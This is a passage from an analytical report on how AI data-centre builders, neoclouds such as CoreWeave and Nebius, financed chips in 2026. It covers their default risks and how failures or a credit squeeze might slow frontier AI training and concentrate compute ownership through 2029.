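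Wallstreetcn stresses that borrowers were still getting their money and that no major deal had been withdrawn. But Parekh reports that worldwide AI debt sales fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Monthly totals can mislead because a few huge loans can dominate them, and two Oracle projects alone raised $38 billion. Still, an 80% fall fits the other signs that lenders were pulling back.

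The hyperscalers were part of the cause, because they had sold almost $160 billion of bonds by then, which gave investors safer ways to lend to the AI industry. Government bond yields had also risen, so risky borrowers had to offer higher returns. One banker told The Information that some investors who used to finance inexperienced developers could now get similar returns from safer bonds.

Smaller neoclouds had a harder time. Firmus, which rents out Nvidia chips in Australia and Singapore, called off its stock-market listing in October, when it had up to $550 million of advance payments for chips due by December. At the end of October, TensorWave had a $6.5 billion lease on a planned data hall in Texas, but nobody had yet financed the construction. The lease already relies on the credit of AMD, which makes TensorWave's chips.

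Nebius raised more money but for a shorter time. In October Citi agreed to lend it $3.5 billion for 364 days, at 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate for dollar loans. Morningstar's *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs* (2026) reports that the margin over SOFR can rise to 3.5 points and that Nebius's shares fell 7.3% on the news, though they were still up 90% for the year.

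*Bridge Facility, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes Nebius's loan as a bridge loan, meant to give the borrower time to arrange a longer one. The charge rises every 90 days to encourage Nebius to replace the loan quickly, but an extra 0.75 percentage points on $3.5 billion is only $26 million a year. The larger risk is that Nebius must repay or replace the whole loan by 16 October 2027, when the chips it buys will be at most a year old. If lenders are unwilling then, Nebius could run short of cash even if every chip is rented.

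Advance payments from customers have become an important alternative to loans. EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Access to $3.5 Billion Citi Financing Facility* (2026) says that customers paid in advance in about 70% of Nebius's second-quarter deals, covering 50% to 60% of the related capital spending. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of advance payments and deposits in the three months after its November results. Such payments carry no interest, but they make a neocloud's spending depend on its customers' ability to raise money.

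CoreWeave itself could still borrow, but lenders were evidently much more willing to rely on its customers than on the company. In November its finance chief ruled out new unsecured debt for the parent company through 2027 at current yields. CoreWeave was also planning a loan secured on customer contracts, at an expected yield of 7% to 7.5%. Dina reports that this is about half the yield on CoreWeave's junk bonds, which would put the bonds at around 14% to 15%.

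### Predictions of mass failure

On 25 October Elon Musk wrote on X that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. He said his company SpaceX was safe because it had already arranged $40 billion of debt and had other income from its Starlink satellite service. Both quotations are from Osmonbekov (2026), *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*.

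Musk would benefit if neoclouds failed. SpaceX owns the AI company xAI and rents computing power to Anthropic, so it competes with neoclouds for customers, chips and loans. His claim about lenders was also too broad. Nebius had arranged its Citi loan days earlier, and CoreWeave was discussing a new loan two weeks later. His description fits the smaller companies better.

Gartner, a research firm, similarly forecast on 14 October that 80% of neoclouds will stop operating by 2030 because of rising costs and services that are too alike. A neocloud can stop operating by selling itself to a rival, so the forecast does not imply that 80% will default. CoreWeave replied to such warnings that "the AI cloud market is not a monolith" and that lenders favour companies with contracts and creditworthy customers.

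Prices for insurance against a CoreWeave default reached a record in mid-October and implied a chance of more than 60% that the company would default within five years. Traders buy this insurance through contracts called credit default swaps. The usual calculation assumes that lenders would recover 40 cents of each dollar after a default:

yearly chance of default ≈ yearly price of insurance ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

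If lenders would lose 60% in a default, an insurance price of about 11% of the insured debt a year implies a yearly default rate of about 18%, or a 60% chance of default over five years. If lenders would recover only 20 cents on the dollar, the same price implies about a 50% chance. Sellers of the insurance also charge extra for taking the risk, so traders probably thought default was less likely than these figures imply. But the price shows that investors regarded a CoreWeave default as a real possibility, even while its chips were in great demand.

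### What lenders could seize

A $5 billion debt package for xAI shows what lenders might get if a borrower defaults. Fortune (2025) reported in June that it consisted of two kinds of term loan and some secured notes, and that the money could help pay for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported its completion on 1 July, alongside $5 billion of new equity.

*Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the contract gave lenders the right to take over Colossus, with its 200,000 GPUs, and rent it to other AI companies until the lenders had recovered their money. McNulty is the only source for this right. The right has probably ended, since Bloomberg's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported in March 2026 that X and xAI were about to repay all of their debt.

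A working Colossus would have been excellent security for the loan. *SpaceXAI Leases Colossus 1 Supercomputer to Anthropic at $5 Billion Annually* (Miller, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Anthropic would rent the cluster for about $5 billion a year for four years, or about $2.60 an hour for each of its 220,000 GPUs. On those terms, lenders who had taken it over could have recovered their whole $5 billion in little more than a year, even after paying for electricity.

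Whoever took over the cluster would first have had to keep it running. McNulty points out that a cluster's value depends on the staff who know which racks overheat, which cooling loops are unreliable and how to move work off a failing server. She estimates from the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run that 200,000 GPUs would have about 50 failures a day. Most of those interruptions did not destroy a chip, but staff must still deal with each one. Some faulty chips produce wrong results without stopping, so a buyer can't judge a cluster just by checking that it is running.

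Lenders who accept GPUs as collateral have little more than rental indexes to judge what the chips are worth, while aircraft lenders have certified appraisers, standard maintenance records and a resale market that dates back to the 1970s. The indexes cover chips that an operator is running in a data centre, so they don't measure what seized servers would sell for. McNulty thinks this uncertainty helps explain why xAI paid as much as 12.5% interest on the 2025 debt.

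Delays in seizing and reselling the chips make the problem worse. In the example above, a neocloud with chips that lose 30% of their value a year owes $42 million after two years on chips worth $49 million. If the lender then takes six months to seize and resell them, their value falls to about $41 million, which is less than the debt. In the United States, a borrower that files for bankruptcy can usually stop lenders from seizing equipment while a court supervises its affairs. If the neocloud rents its building, the lender must also pay the landlord or move the servers.

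Feeley expects sites with a working grid connection to keep most of their value after defaults, as mining sites did after 2022. If he is right, landlords and lenders with claims on buildings and power are in a stronger position than those with claims on chips alone. A chip lender will often do best to keep the existing staff and customers in place and accept later repayment.

### The customers' finances

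Lenders who rely on customer contracts are relying on companies that lose money. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, spending about $2 for every dollar of revenue. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.

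Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, according to Wallstreetcn, and its draft listing documents show more than $500 billion of commitments for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic can meet such commitments only if their revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding them.

A take-or-pay contract helps a neocloud collect from a customer that doesn't want to pay, but not from one that has run out of money. If investors lost confidence in AI, neoclouds would probably find it harder to borrow just as their customers found it harder to pay. Even a customer that can afford its contract could negotiate a lower rent if prices fell, because a neocloud with loan payments due can't easily leave thousands of chips idle during a dispute.

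Meta's contract with CoreWeave carries less of this risk because Meta has a large advertising business. The safety of the $132.5 billion backlog therefore depends on how much of it comes from customers like Meta and how much from customers like OpenAI, and CoreWeave's customer letters do not include that breakdown.

### How the hyperscalers compare

The five hyperscalers have also begun to spend more on capex than their operations bring in, but only by about 3% over the first nine months of 2026. CoreWeave spent almost five times its operating cash flow on equipment in the third quarter. Its negative free cash flow for the nine months was $17.9 billion, compared with $14 billion for all five hyperscalers combined.

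A hyperscaler could stop buying chips, apart from those it has already committed to buy, and return to a large surplus within months. If CoreWeave stopped, it would need about six years to repay its debt at its third-quarter rate of operating cash flow. CoreWeave expects its chips to last about that long, and the repayments would leave no money to replace them.

The hyperscalers also pay much less to borrow. Wallstreetcn reported that the extra yield investors want on hyperscaler bonds had risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point so far in 2026. That is small next to the roughly 7-point gap between CoreWeave's junk bonds and its planned contract-backed loan.

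Some of the neoclouds' risk still falls on stronger companies. Google would have to pay Fluidstack's landlords if Fluidstack could not, and AMD has backed TensorWave with its own credit. Oracle is in a weaker position than the other hyperscalers because its capex overtook its operating cash flow earlier and it relies on projects that developers finance with debt.

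## What would failures among compute providers do to the pace of frontier training?

If a neocloud failed, its running chips would probably stay in use, but the chips and sites it had not finished paying for would be at risk. Frontier developers would lose little computing power at first, but their computing power could grow more slowly a year or two later. The size of the slowdown would depend mostly on whether the hyperscalers also cut their purchases, because neoclouds own at most about a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

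### How a default would unfold

A provider's failure would probably start with a late data centre, because a neocloud's customers owe rent only once it delivers working chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, lists the ways CoreWeave's deals could unwind, one customer at a time, and puts delay first. It reads the filed contracts as giving the customers the options and leaving CoreWeave with the risk of not delivering.

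Delay hurts CoreWeave's parent company before it hurts the lenders to each deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, reviewed seven of the company's loan agreements and found that each deal's income pays that deal's own loan first. The parent must pay bond interest and equipment suppliers from what is left. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, between 43% and 62% of the principal due in 2027 is on debts outside the deal loans. The parent could therefore run out of money while most of CoreWeave's clusters were still earning enough to repay the loans secured on them.

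In the United States, a company in that position usually files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets its managers keep running it and stops lenders from seizing chips without the court's permission. With the court's approval, the company can take on debt that ranks ahead of its old debts, keep the contracts it wants and drop the others. Customers generally can't cancel just because their provider has filed.

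However, lenders can ask the court to protect them while their collateral loses value. Chips that lose 30% of their value a year lose about 3% a month, or $30 million in the first month on a $1 billion cluster. The judge may order the company to compensate lenders for that loss, or let them take the chips. This gives chip lenders a strong reason to push for a quick sale of the whole working cluster. Core Scientific and Global Crossing both kept their equipment running throughout their bankruptcies.

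Specialists interviewed in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expect the same for AI chips. They say the assets may change owners and prices, but customers should notice little. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, a technology research firm, says customers who only train models on a neocloud can move to another provider with "maybe some delay". Moving inference is harder because live data and services have to move too. Greg Clark of GDT, an IT services company, warns that customers may not find spare capacity elsewhere.

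Mueller's point applies better to ordinary businesses than to frontier developers. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips connected at one site, and few providers have a cluster of that size free. A developer whose provider failed could resume the run from its last saved state, but it might wait months for another cluster. Developers who had paid in advance would also lose money, because customers whose provider fails before delivering usually rank behind its secured lenders. CoreWeave's finance chief said that customers had prepaid on 70% of its deals in 2026, in some cases for the whole contract.

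### Half-built sites and unfilled orders

Unfinished projects are much easier to stop than running ones. In October 2026 Microsoft cancelled a British data-centre project with the neocloud Nscale, which may endanger Nscale's stock-market listing, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). Nscale also has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic that depends on a planned data centre in West Virginia. Anthropic could end the contract if Nscale fails to raise the money or misses its deadlines, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (iNews24, 2026), a Korean news article that cites the Financial Times. The same article counts at least 47 large American data-centre projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that failed to win approval, in 2026. Power shortages and permit problems caused many of these, so credit is only part of the explanation.

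If CoreWeave abandoned the 2.9 gigawatts it has contracted but not yet opened, and nobody else used them, the world would lose roughly 3.5 million H100-equivalents of future capacity, assuming the sites would have used Nvidia's B300 chips. That is about a seventh of the capacity that probably came online worldwide in 2026, and CoreWeave would have installed those chips over several years.

If another buyer had the money and a building with power, it would take the chips that a failed company had ordered, and the world's compute additions would barely change. If nobody wanted the chips, Nvidia would cut production, though perhaps not at once. Manufacturers kept delivering Bitcoin mining machines for a year after Bitcoin's price began to fall in 2021.

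| What the provider has | What probably happens | When developers would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in service | A new owner or the reorganised company goes on renting them out | Within weeks, mostly through new prices and terms |
| Chips delivered but not installed | Another operator installs them if it has the power | After one to three quarters |
| Chips on order | Another buyer takes them, or the manufacturer cuts production | After two to four quarters |
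| Sites under construction | A new owner finishes them, late, or abandons them | After one to two years |
| Contracts for sites not yet started | Customers cancel or look elsewhere | After two years or more |

The dates are rough because they rest on Epoch AI's assumption that chips come into use between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold, and on a construction time of one to two years for a large data centre.

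One failure could also lead to others. Hoffman (2026), in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, describes the financing of AI projects as a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and payments due only when a project reaches a milestone. If one piece falls through, the project's backers and insurers can lose money, and they may then refuse to back the next project, even one run by a healthy company.

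### How much room frontier developers have

Frontier developers use less than half of the world's compute stock, so they can keep growing for a while even if the stock does not. Epoch AI estimated this share for the five best-supplied developers at the end of 2025. The table gives its later median estimate for each developer and that developer's share of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation.

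| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
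| Total | 6.13 million | – | 38% |

Google and Meta use much of their computing power to recommend content and advertisements, and about half of Google's goes to cloud customers. Smaller AI companies, open-weight models, and models for images, video or biology use much of the rest. A frontier developer that outbids these users can take over their chips without anyone building a data centre.

That room is shrinking fast. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. In an August 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicted that two developers would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He expects their power capacity to triple each year while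 the world's doubles, and to reach 54 gigawatts by then, according to a summary of the interview by The AI Corner, a newsletter.

The growth Patel forecasts, from 18 gigawatts to 54 in one year, would cost about $1.8 trillion at the $50 billion per gigawatt that Jensen Huang quotes. That is nearly twice what banks expect the whole industry to spend in 2027. The trend can't continue if lenders and investors pull back.

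Slower growth in the world's compute stock would also shorten the time that frontier labs could keep growing by taking a larger share of it. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their computing power in 2026, as Epoch AI expected in May, while the world's total grew 2.5-fold. Together they would then have about 29% of the total by the end of the year. The table shows how long they could go on quadrupling before they needed 80% of it.

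| Yearly growth in the world's compute stock | Years until the two need 80% of it |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.5 |
| 2 times | 1.4 |
| 1.5 times | 1.0 |
| None | 0.7 |

After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI points out that quadrupling every year would then require AI capex to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion, which it considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Some slowdown is therefore likely within a few years even if no provider fails.

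### The case that a crash would slow AI sharply

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has written about what a crash in AI stocks could mean. One of his readers argued in a comment that a crash could slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. In the reader's view, AI progress depends on rapid growth in computing power and on better algorithms. Both require investment to rise every year and more people to join the field, and a crash would stop that rise. By contrast, the reader says, a fall in investment would have done little harm to iPhone technology in 2017, when Apple held more than $250 billion in cash and had no good way to invest it.

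According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on computing power. The company spends about twice its revenue, so it would have to cut its spending by about half if investors stopped covering the difference. Research is easier to cut than the chips that serve paying users. Researchers who hold much of their pay in shares might also leave if the shares lost most of their value.

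The build-out relies heavily on credit. The AI Corner reports that in Patel's model, cloud companies spend about $11 trillion on capex from 2024 to 2029 and must borrow more than $5 trillion of it. If all lenders withdrew and nobody replaced them, spending would fall by almost half.

### The case that it would not

In reply to the comment, Todd said that past investment had already locked in much of the growth in computing power. If companies cut capex now, he argued, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have attracted new money. The reader now thinks lower investment and weaker progress are less likely to reinforce each other. The delays in the earlier table support Todd's timing. He concedes, though, that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot.

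Todd also argued that AI stocks could crash without much effect on investment, because the hyperscalers' revenues don't rise and fall much with the economy. He now accepts that this was more plausible when capex was much lower relative to revenue and companies borrowed less to pay for it.

Another argument is that training takes only a small part of the spending. Companies build most new capacity to serve users, and that capacity needs years of rent to pay for itself, whereas a developer can shrink or postpone a training run within weeks. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. If it again used half for research and training, that would be $25 billion, while the five hyperscalers were spending roughly $740 billion a year on capex. A bust could therefore cancel a large amount of planned capacity and still leave enough for training. In a glut, developers could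 also rent the leftover chips cheaply. If H100 rents fell back to their October 2025 level, a fixed budget would buy about 74% more computing power than at late November 2026 prices.

Cheap rents would help less than this suggests. Epoch AI says OpenAI rents mostly on long-term contracts, so it would keep paying the old price for most of its chips. Those contracts also make its spending on computing power hard to cut quickly. If users left, OpenAI could easily move idle chips from inference to training, provided it could still pay for them.

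Whether developers could pay depends on how much they earn from each chip. According to The AI Corner, Patel estimates that Anthropic earns about $50 million a year from each megawatt it uses for inference, while a megawatt costs $10–15 million a year. On those figures, the revenue from one megawatt serving users covers its own cost and that of at least two more used in training, before staff and other costs. Anthropic could then keep training without investors. Patel thinks developers will shift more of their computing power towards research, from a historical share of about 60%, though he admits few others share this view.

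His estimates date from the summer of 2026, when computing power was scarce and customers paid high prices. He also thought that OpenAI might become profitable in the third quarter, but it made a large loss. A developer with Anthropic's margins could probably keep training through a credit crisis, but one with OpenAI's losses would need investors to keep funding it.

### Weak demand, costly credit or newer chips

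The two cases assume different reasons for providers failing. A neocloud could go bankrupt because credit became too expensive, because customers wanted less computing power, or because newer chips made its own chips hard to rent out. Each cause would affect training differently.

Costly credit is the best explanation for the squeeze of 2026, because AI debt sales collapsed while H100 rents held up. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, reports that investors had begun to ask whether there is enough capital to fund everyone's plans. According to Wallstreetcn, a project that needs to return 12% no longer makes sense to build if its loans cost nearly as much. When credit is the cause, customers still want the chips, so running clusters stay busy and are easy to sell. The harm comes later, as fewer new sites open and rents rise. Parekh expects this milder outcome, in which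 companies still build the capacity but take longer.

Provider failures would slow frontier training most if weak demand caused them. Rents would fall, but so would developers' revenue, and investors would have less reason to cover developers' losses. Few buyers would want a failed company's chips and sites, so more of the planned capacity would never be built. The unsold servers and falling B300 rents of late November 2026 could be an early sign of weak demand, although H100 rents were still rising.

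If newer chips caused the failures, frontier training would probably benefit. A neocloud with three-year-old H100s might default because its customers had moved to faster B300s. Its lenders would lose money, but the world's computing power would keep growing, and smaller developers could rent the old chips cheaply. In this case, forecasters would see the gap between rents for old and new chips widen while rents for the newest chips held up. Falling rents for all chips would suggest that weak demand caused the failures, and rising rents with few new loans would suggest that tight credit did.

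### Three scenarios to the end of 2029

The effect on frontier developers' compute can be estimated for three cases: neoclouds alone fail, all additions stop growing, and additions halve. The estimates use the following assumptions:

- The world has 40 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2026, up from 16 million a year earlier, so 24 million started work during the year.
- The five leading developers use 20 million of them, or half. This follows if OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their computing power in 2026 and the other three grew in line with the world.
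- Their share rises by ten percentage points a year in every case, reaching 80% at the end of 2029. Other users keep the remaining fifth.
- Without failures, yearly additions grow 1.8-fold. Analysts' forecasts for 2026 and 2027 imply spending growth of about 37%, and each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year.
- When neoclouds fail, their running chips stay in service, but they never buy another, and nobody takes their place. They would have bought 20% of additions. This is close to the most they could have bought, since Epoch AI found that hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Chinese customers owned about 5%, and xAI owned about 3%.
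- With flat additions, 24 million H100-equivalents start work each year. With halved additions, 12 million do.
- Every change takes effect at the start of 2027, and chips last six years. The last column shows the result if they last three.

| Millions of H100-equivalents used by the five developers | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2029, three-year chip life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
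| No failures | 20 | 50 | 112 | 239 | 209 |
| Neoclouds alone fail | 20 | 45 | 95 | 198 | 167 |
| Additions stay flat | 20 | 38 | 61 | 88 | 58 |
| Additions halve | 20 | 31 | 44 | 60 | 29 |

If every neocloud failed, the five developers would have about 17% less computing power by the end of 2029, a delay of about three months. The loss would be smaller if hyperscalers took over some of the unfilled orders. Some developers might lose more than others, because OpenAI relies on CoreWeave, while Google DeepMind depends much less on outside providers.

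Flat additions would matter far more. After three years, the five would have just over four times as much computing power, compared with twelve times as much without the slowdown. Much of that growth would come from taking over other users' share. If the five's share stayed at half, they would have 55 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029 instead of 88 million. Once their share reached 80%, it would stop rising, and their computing power would grow by only about 19% in 2030, compared with 44% in 2029.

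If additions halved, the five developers' computing power would depend heavily on how long chips last. With a six-year life, it would triple in three years. With a three-year life, it would peak at about 34 million in 2028 and then fall as the many chips bought in 2026 were retired. The six-year life seems more likely, since owners would probably keep old chips longer in a bust.

The last two cases are too pessimistic because they assume that additions change immediately. If chips already on order arrived as planned in 2027 and additions fell to 12 million a year only from 2028, the five developers would have about 84 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029 instead of 60 million. The share assumed for these developers is probably too high for a bust caused by weak demand, since developers with falling revenue would struggle to outbid other users.

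Training could hold up better than these totals suggest, because developers choose how to divide their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025. A developer that raised the research share from half to two-thirds would have a third more computing power for research with the same chips. It could also protect its largest training run by cutting experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. However, researchers find better algorithms through those experiments. The AI Corner estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, AI would keep improving quickly even with flat additions of computing power. But if it depends on ever more experiments and staff, slower growth in computing power would also slow progress in algorithms.

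## Would a shake-out concentrate computing power in fewer hands?

A shake-out, in which weaker providers fail or sell themselves, would probably concentrate ownership of AI chips, mainly because the survivors would buy most of the new chips. Taking over the failed companies' old chips would matter much less. Cheap used chips could still widen access, but mostly for work that needs thousands of chips rather than hundreds of thousands.

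### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Alphabet owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. The true rise may be smaller, because Epoch AI does not count the chips that Google made for itself before 2023, and including them would raise the earlier figure.

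If the world's total grew about sevenfold between those dates, the five companies must have bought about 72% of the computing power sold in between. If they kept buying that proportion, their share of the total would level off at about 72%, so something else would have to change to push it much higher.

Chinese companies owned a little over 5% and xAI about 3%. The rest belonged to neoclouds, government-sponsored "sovereign AI" projects, and buyers that Epoch AI can't identify.

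These figures give little information about who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip under the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear. Some chips are also rented out twice, since Microsoft rents computing power from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers.

Use of computing power could become more concentrated even if ownership did not. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while the computing power of all chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

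### Why failures would favour the largest owners

The largest companies can still borrow when others can't. Feeley argues that lenders now ask whether a borrower could repay even if the price of computing power collapsed. Amazon could repay from its retail income, but a neocloud's income, collateral and customers would all weaken at the same time.

Insurance rules reinforce this. Life insurers are the main lenders in private data-centre debt, and American rules require them to hold capital equal to about 1% of the value of a bond rated A−, but 9.5% for one rated B. A borrower whose rating falls to junk therefore loses many of its long-term lenders.

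A neocloud's borrowing rate also depends on its customers' credit. According to Feeley, CoreWeave paid 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate in March on a GPU-backed loan rated investment grade, and 5.5 points above it in August on one that relied on customers with weak ratings or none. In the earlier example of a $70 million loan for 2,500 chips, the extra 3.25 points would cost about $2.3 million in the first year, or 13 cents for each rented hour. A neocloud could survive that while chips are scarce, but it would be in much more trouble if lenders refused to renew the loan.

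Strong buyers also want the sites, because taking over a working one avoids most of the wait for a grid connection. Feeley reports that American power projects completed in 2025 took a median of 61 months from requesting a connection to starting operation. That figure covers power plants and batteries, so it is only a rough guide for data centres.

Lenders who have taken over a cluster would prefer one reliable tenant for all of it, because the chips lose value while staff look for hundreds of small customers. Few companies could rent 100,000 chips at once, and most of them are hyperscalers or frontier developers.

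The table shows the hyperscalers' estimated share at the end of 2029. It starts from the earlier scenarios' world total of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, of which hyperscalers own 71% and neoclouds 20%. Without failures, yearly additions grow 1.8-fold and hyperscalers buy 72% of them. Chips last six years.

| What happens from the start of 2027 | Hyperscalers' share, end of 2029 |
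|---|---|
| No failures | 72% |
| Hyperscalers take over all the neoclouds' existing chips, and new companies replace the neoclouds as buyers | 75% |
| Neoclouds stop buying and nobody replaces them | 87% |
| Neoclouds stop buying and hyperscalers buy those chips too | 89% |

Chips already running at the end of 2026 matter little here because they would make up only about 13% of the stock three years later. The last two figures are upper limits, since neoclouds probably own less than 20%.

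AlixPartners consultants quoted in Fierce Network's *Frenzied investment in AI is headed toward mass consolidation* expect AI start-ups to merge first, then neoclouds, and the largest platforms only after several years. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a bust like those of the railways unless regulators act first.

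There are reasons to doubt the strongest version of this prediction. The hyperscalers' capital spending already exceeds their operating cash flow, so they may not want to buy much more. Feeley also says a sustained recovery in H100 rents would change his view. He said he saw none in October, but rents had recovered about half of their earlier fall by spring and were still rising in late November.

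### How Colossus 1 changed users within weeks

A whole cluster can change users without a bankruptcy. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 from SpaceX. It said the deal would give it access to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts "within the month".

Both sides had strong reasons to move quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its first-quarter revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Musk said SpaceX had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. The Miami Herald describes an internal memo that put xAI's use of its chips at only 11%.

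Epoch AI rates Colossus 1 at about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That was almost a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and nearly half of what xAI was using. SpaceX still owned every chip, so the rental moved all of it from one frontier developer to another without changing the ownership figures.

SpaceX's listing documents, quoted by Willison (2026), give a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June. The full price is $15 billion a year, three times the $5 billion reported for Colossus 1 alone, because it also covers part of Colossus 2. Either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

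The arrangement then grew. *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), from 钛媒体, reports that Anthropic's filings put the maximum cost at $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. Anthropic expected full delivery in December. Google, the largest owner of AI chips, also agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to filing text that robonomics reproduced in *SpaceX*. That is about $11.50 an hour for each GPU.

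Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue by the third quarter, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). In late November, Anthropic handed some chips back.

A court or lender could probably find a new tenant for a failed provider's cluster almost as fast, if someone needed it as badly as Anthropic did. But Colossus 1 was an unusually easy case because its owner was solvent, its staff were in place, and computing power was very scarce. If weak demand had caused a provider's failure, there might be no such tenant.

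### What cheap used chips could do

Owners who replace their chips early may sell the old ones, and falling rental prices would let more people use them. Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models could remain useful after an AI bust. Universities and small companies could run those models on old chips.

The supply of old chips depends on how fast the industry is growing. The table shows the share of the world's working computing power in chips more than three years old, assuming every chip lasts six years.

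| Yearly growth in additions | Share in chips over three years old |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6% |
| 2 times | 11% |
| 1.5 times | 23% |
| None | 50% |

During a boom, even a buyer who got every old chip would have only a small share of the world's computing power. Used chips could spread computing power widely only after several years of slow growth in the total, which a bust might bring.

Used chips would also have to be cheap compared with new ones. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 cost $43,000 in 2025, which is about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, not counting its server. By the earlier estimates, a used H100 with its share of a server is worth about $35,000 at late November 2026 rents and $15,000 at October 2025 rents, so it is a bargain only at the lower rents.

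Renting avoids the cost of a building. A university that rented 1,000 H100s for 90 days would pay $6.4 million at $2.95 per chip-hour or $3.7 million at $1.70. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would perform about 3e24 operations, roughly ten times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Training GPT-4, which outsiders estimate took about 2e25 operations, would take the same chips about 19 months.

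A cluster of that size would suit research on smaller models, adapting open-weight models to particular tasks, and running tests or agents that don't need fast answers. Most researchers could use it without rewriting their software, because Nvidia remains the default. That finding comes from Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips named in open AI research.

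Old servers would be less useful for frontier training. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, a site that sets the record today would have about 3% of the record capacity three years later. Buyers would also need fast networks to make thousands of chips work on one model, and those networks may not come with the servers.

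Power is a smaller obstacle for modest clusters. A thousand H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts, which costs roughly $1 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, though many universities would still have to build a room with enough power and cooling. Buyers of larger clusters need the kind of site that IDC (2026) says takes years to secure and build, and the hyperscalers want those sites too.

Other countries start with much less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and about 18% everywhere else. American export rules have restricted sales of chips like the H100 to China since 2022, and they cover re-exports of used chips as well as new sales. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, so low rents could widen their access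 without any chips crossing a border.

### Who gains from short and long chip lives

If chips were worth running for only three years, there would be almost nothing to sell second-hand. Every user would have to own, or rent from, a company that could afford new chips. A company that lost access to credit for three years would have no useful chips left. If chips were worth running for six years, a company that had been growing at the industry's pace would still have about 94% of its original computing power after three years without credit.

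A short economic life for chips favours companies with steady cash or cheap debt, mostly the hyperscalers. But it does not protect an existing owner from a rich newcomer, because the fleet the owner has built up soon stops mattering. xAI had no large cluster before the summer of 2024, and by the end of 2025 it used about 4% of the world's computing power.

A long economic life helps buyers of used chips, who pay less upfront and get several years of use. It also helps neoclouds survive a credit squeeze, because they can keep earning from their old chips until lenders return. Hyperscalers benefit too, because they already own most of the chips that would last.

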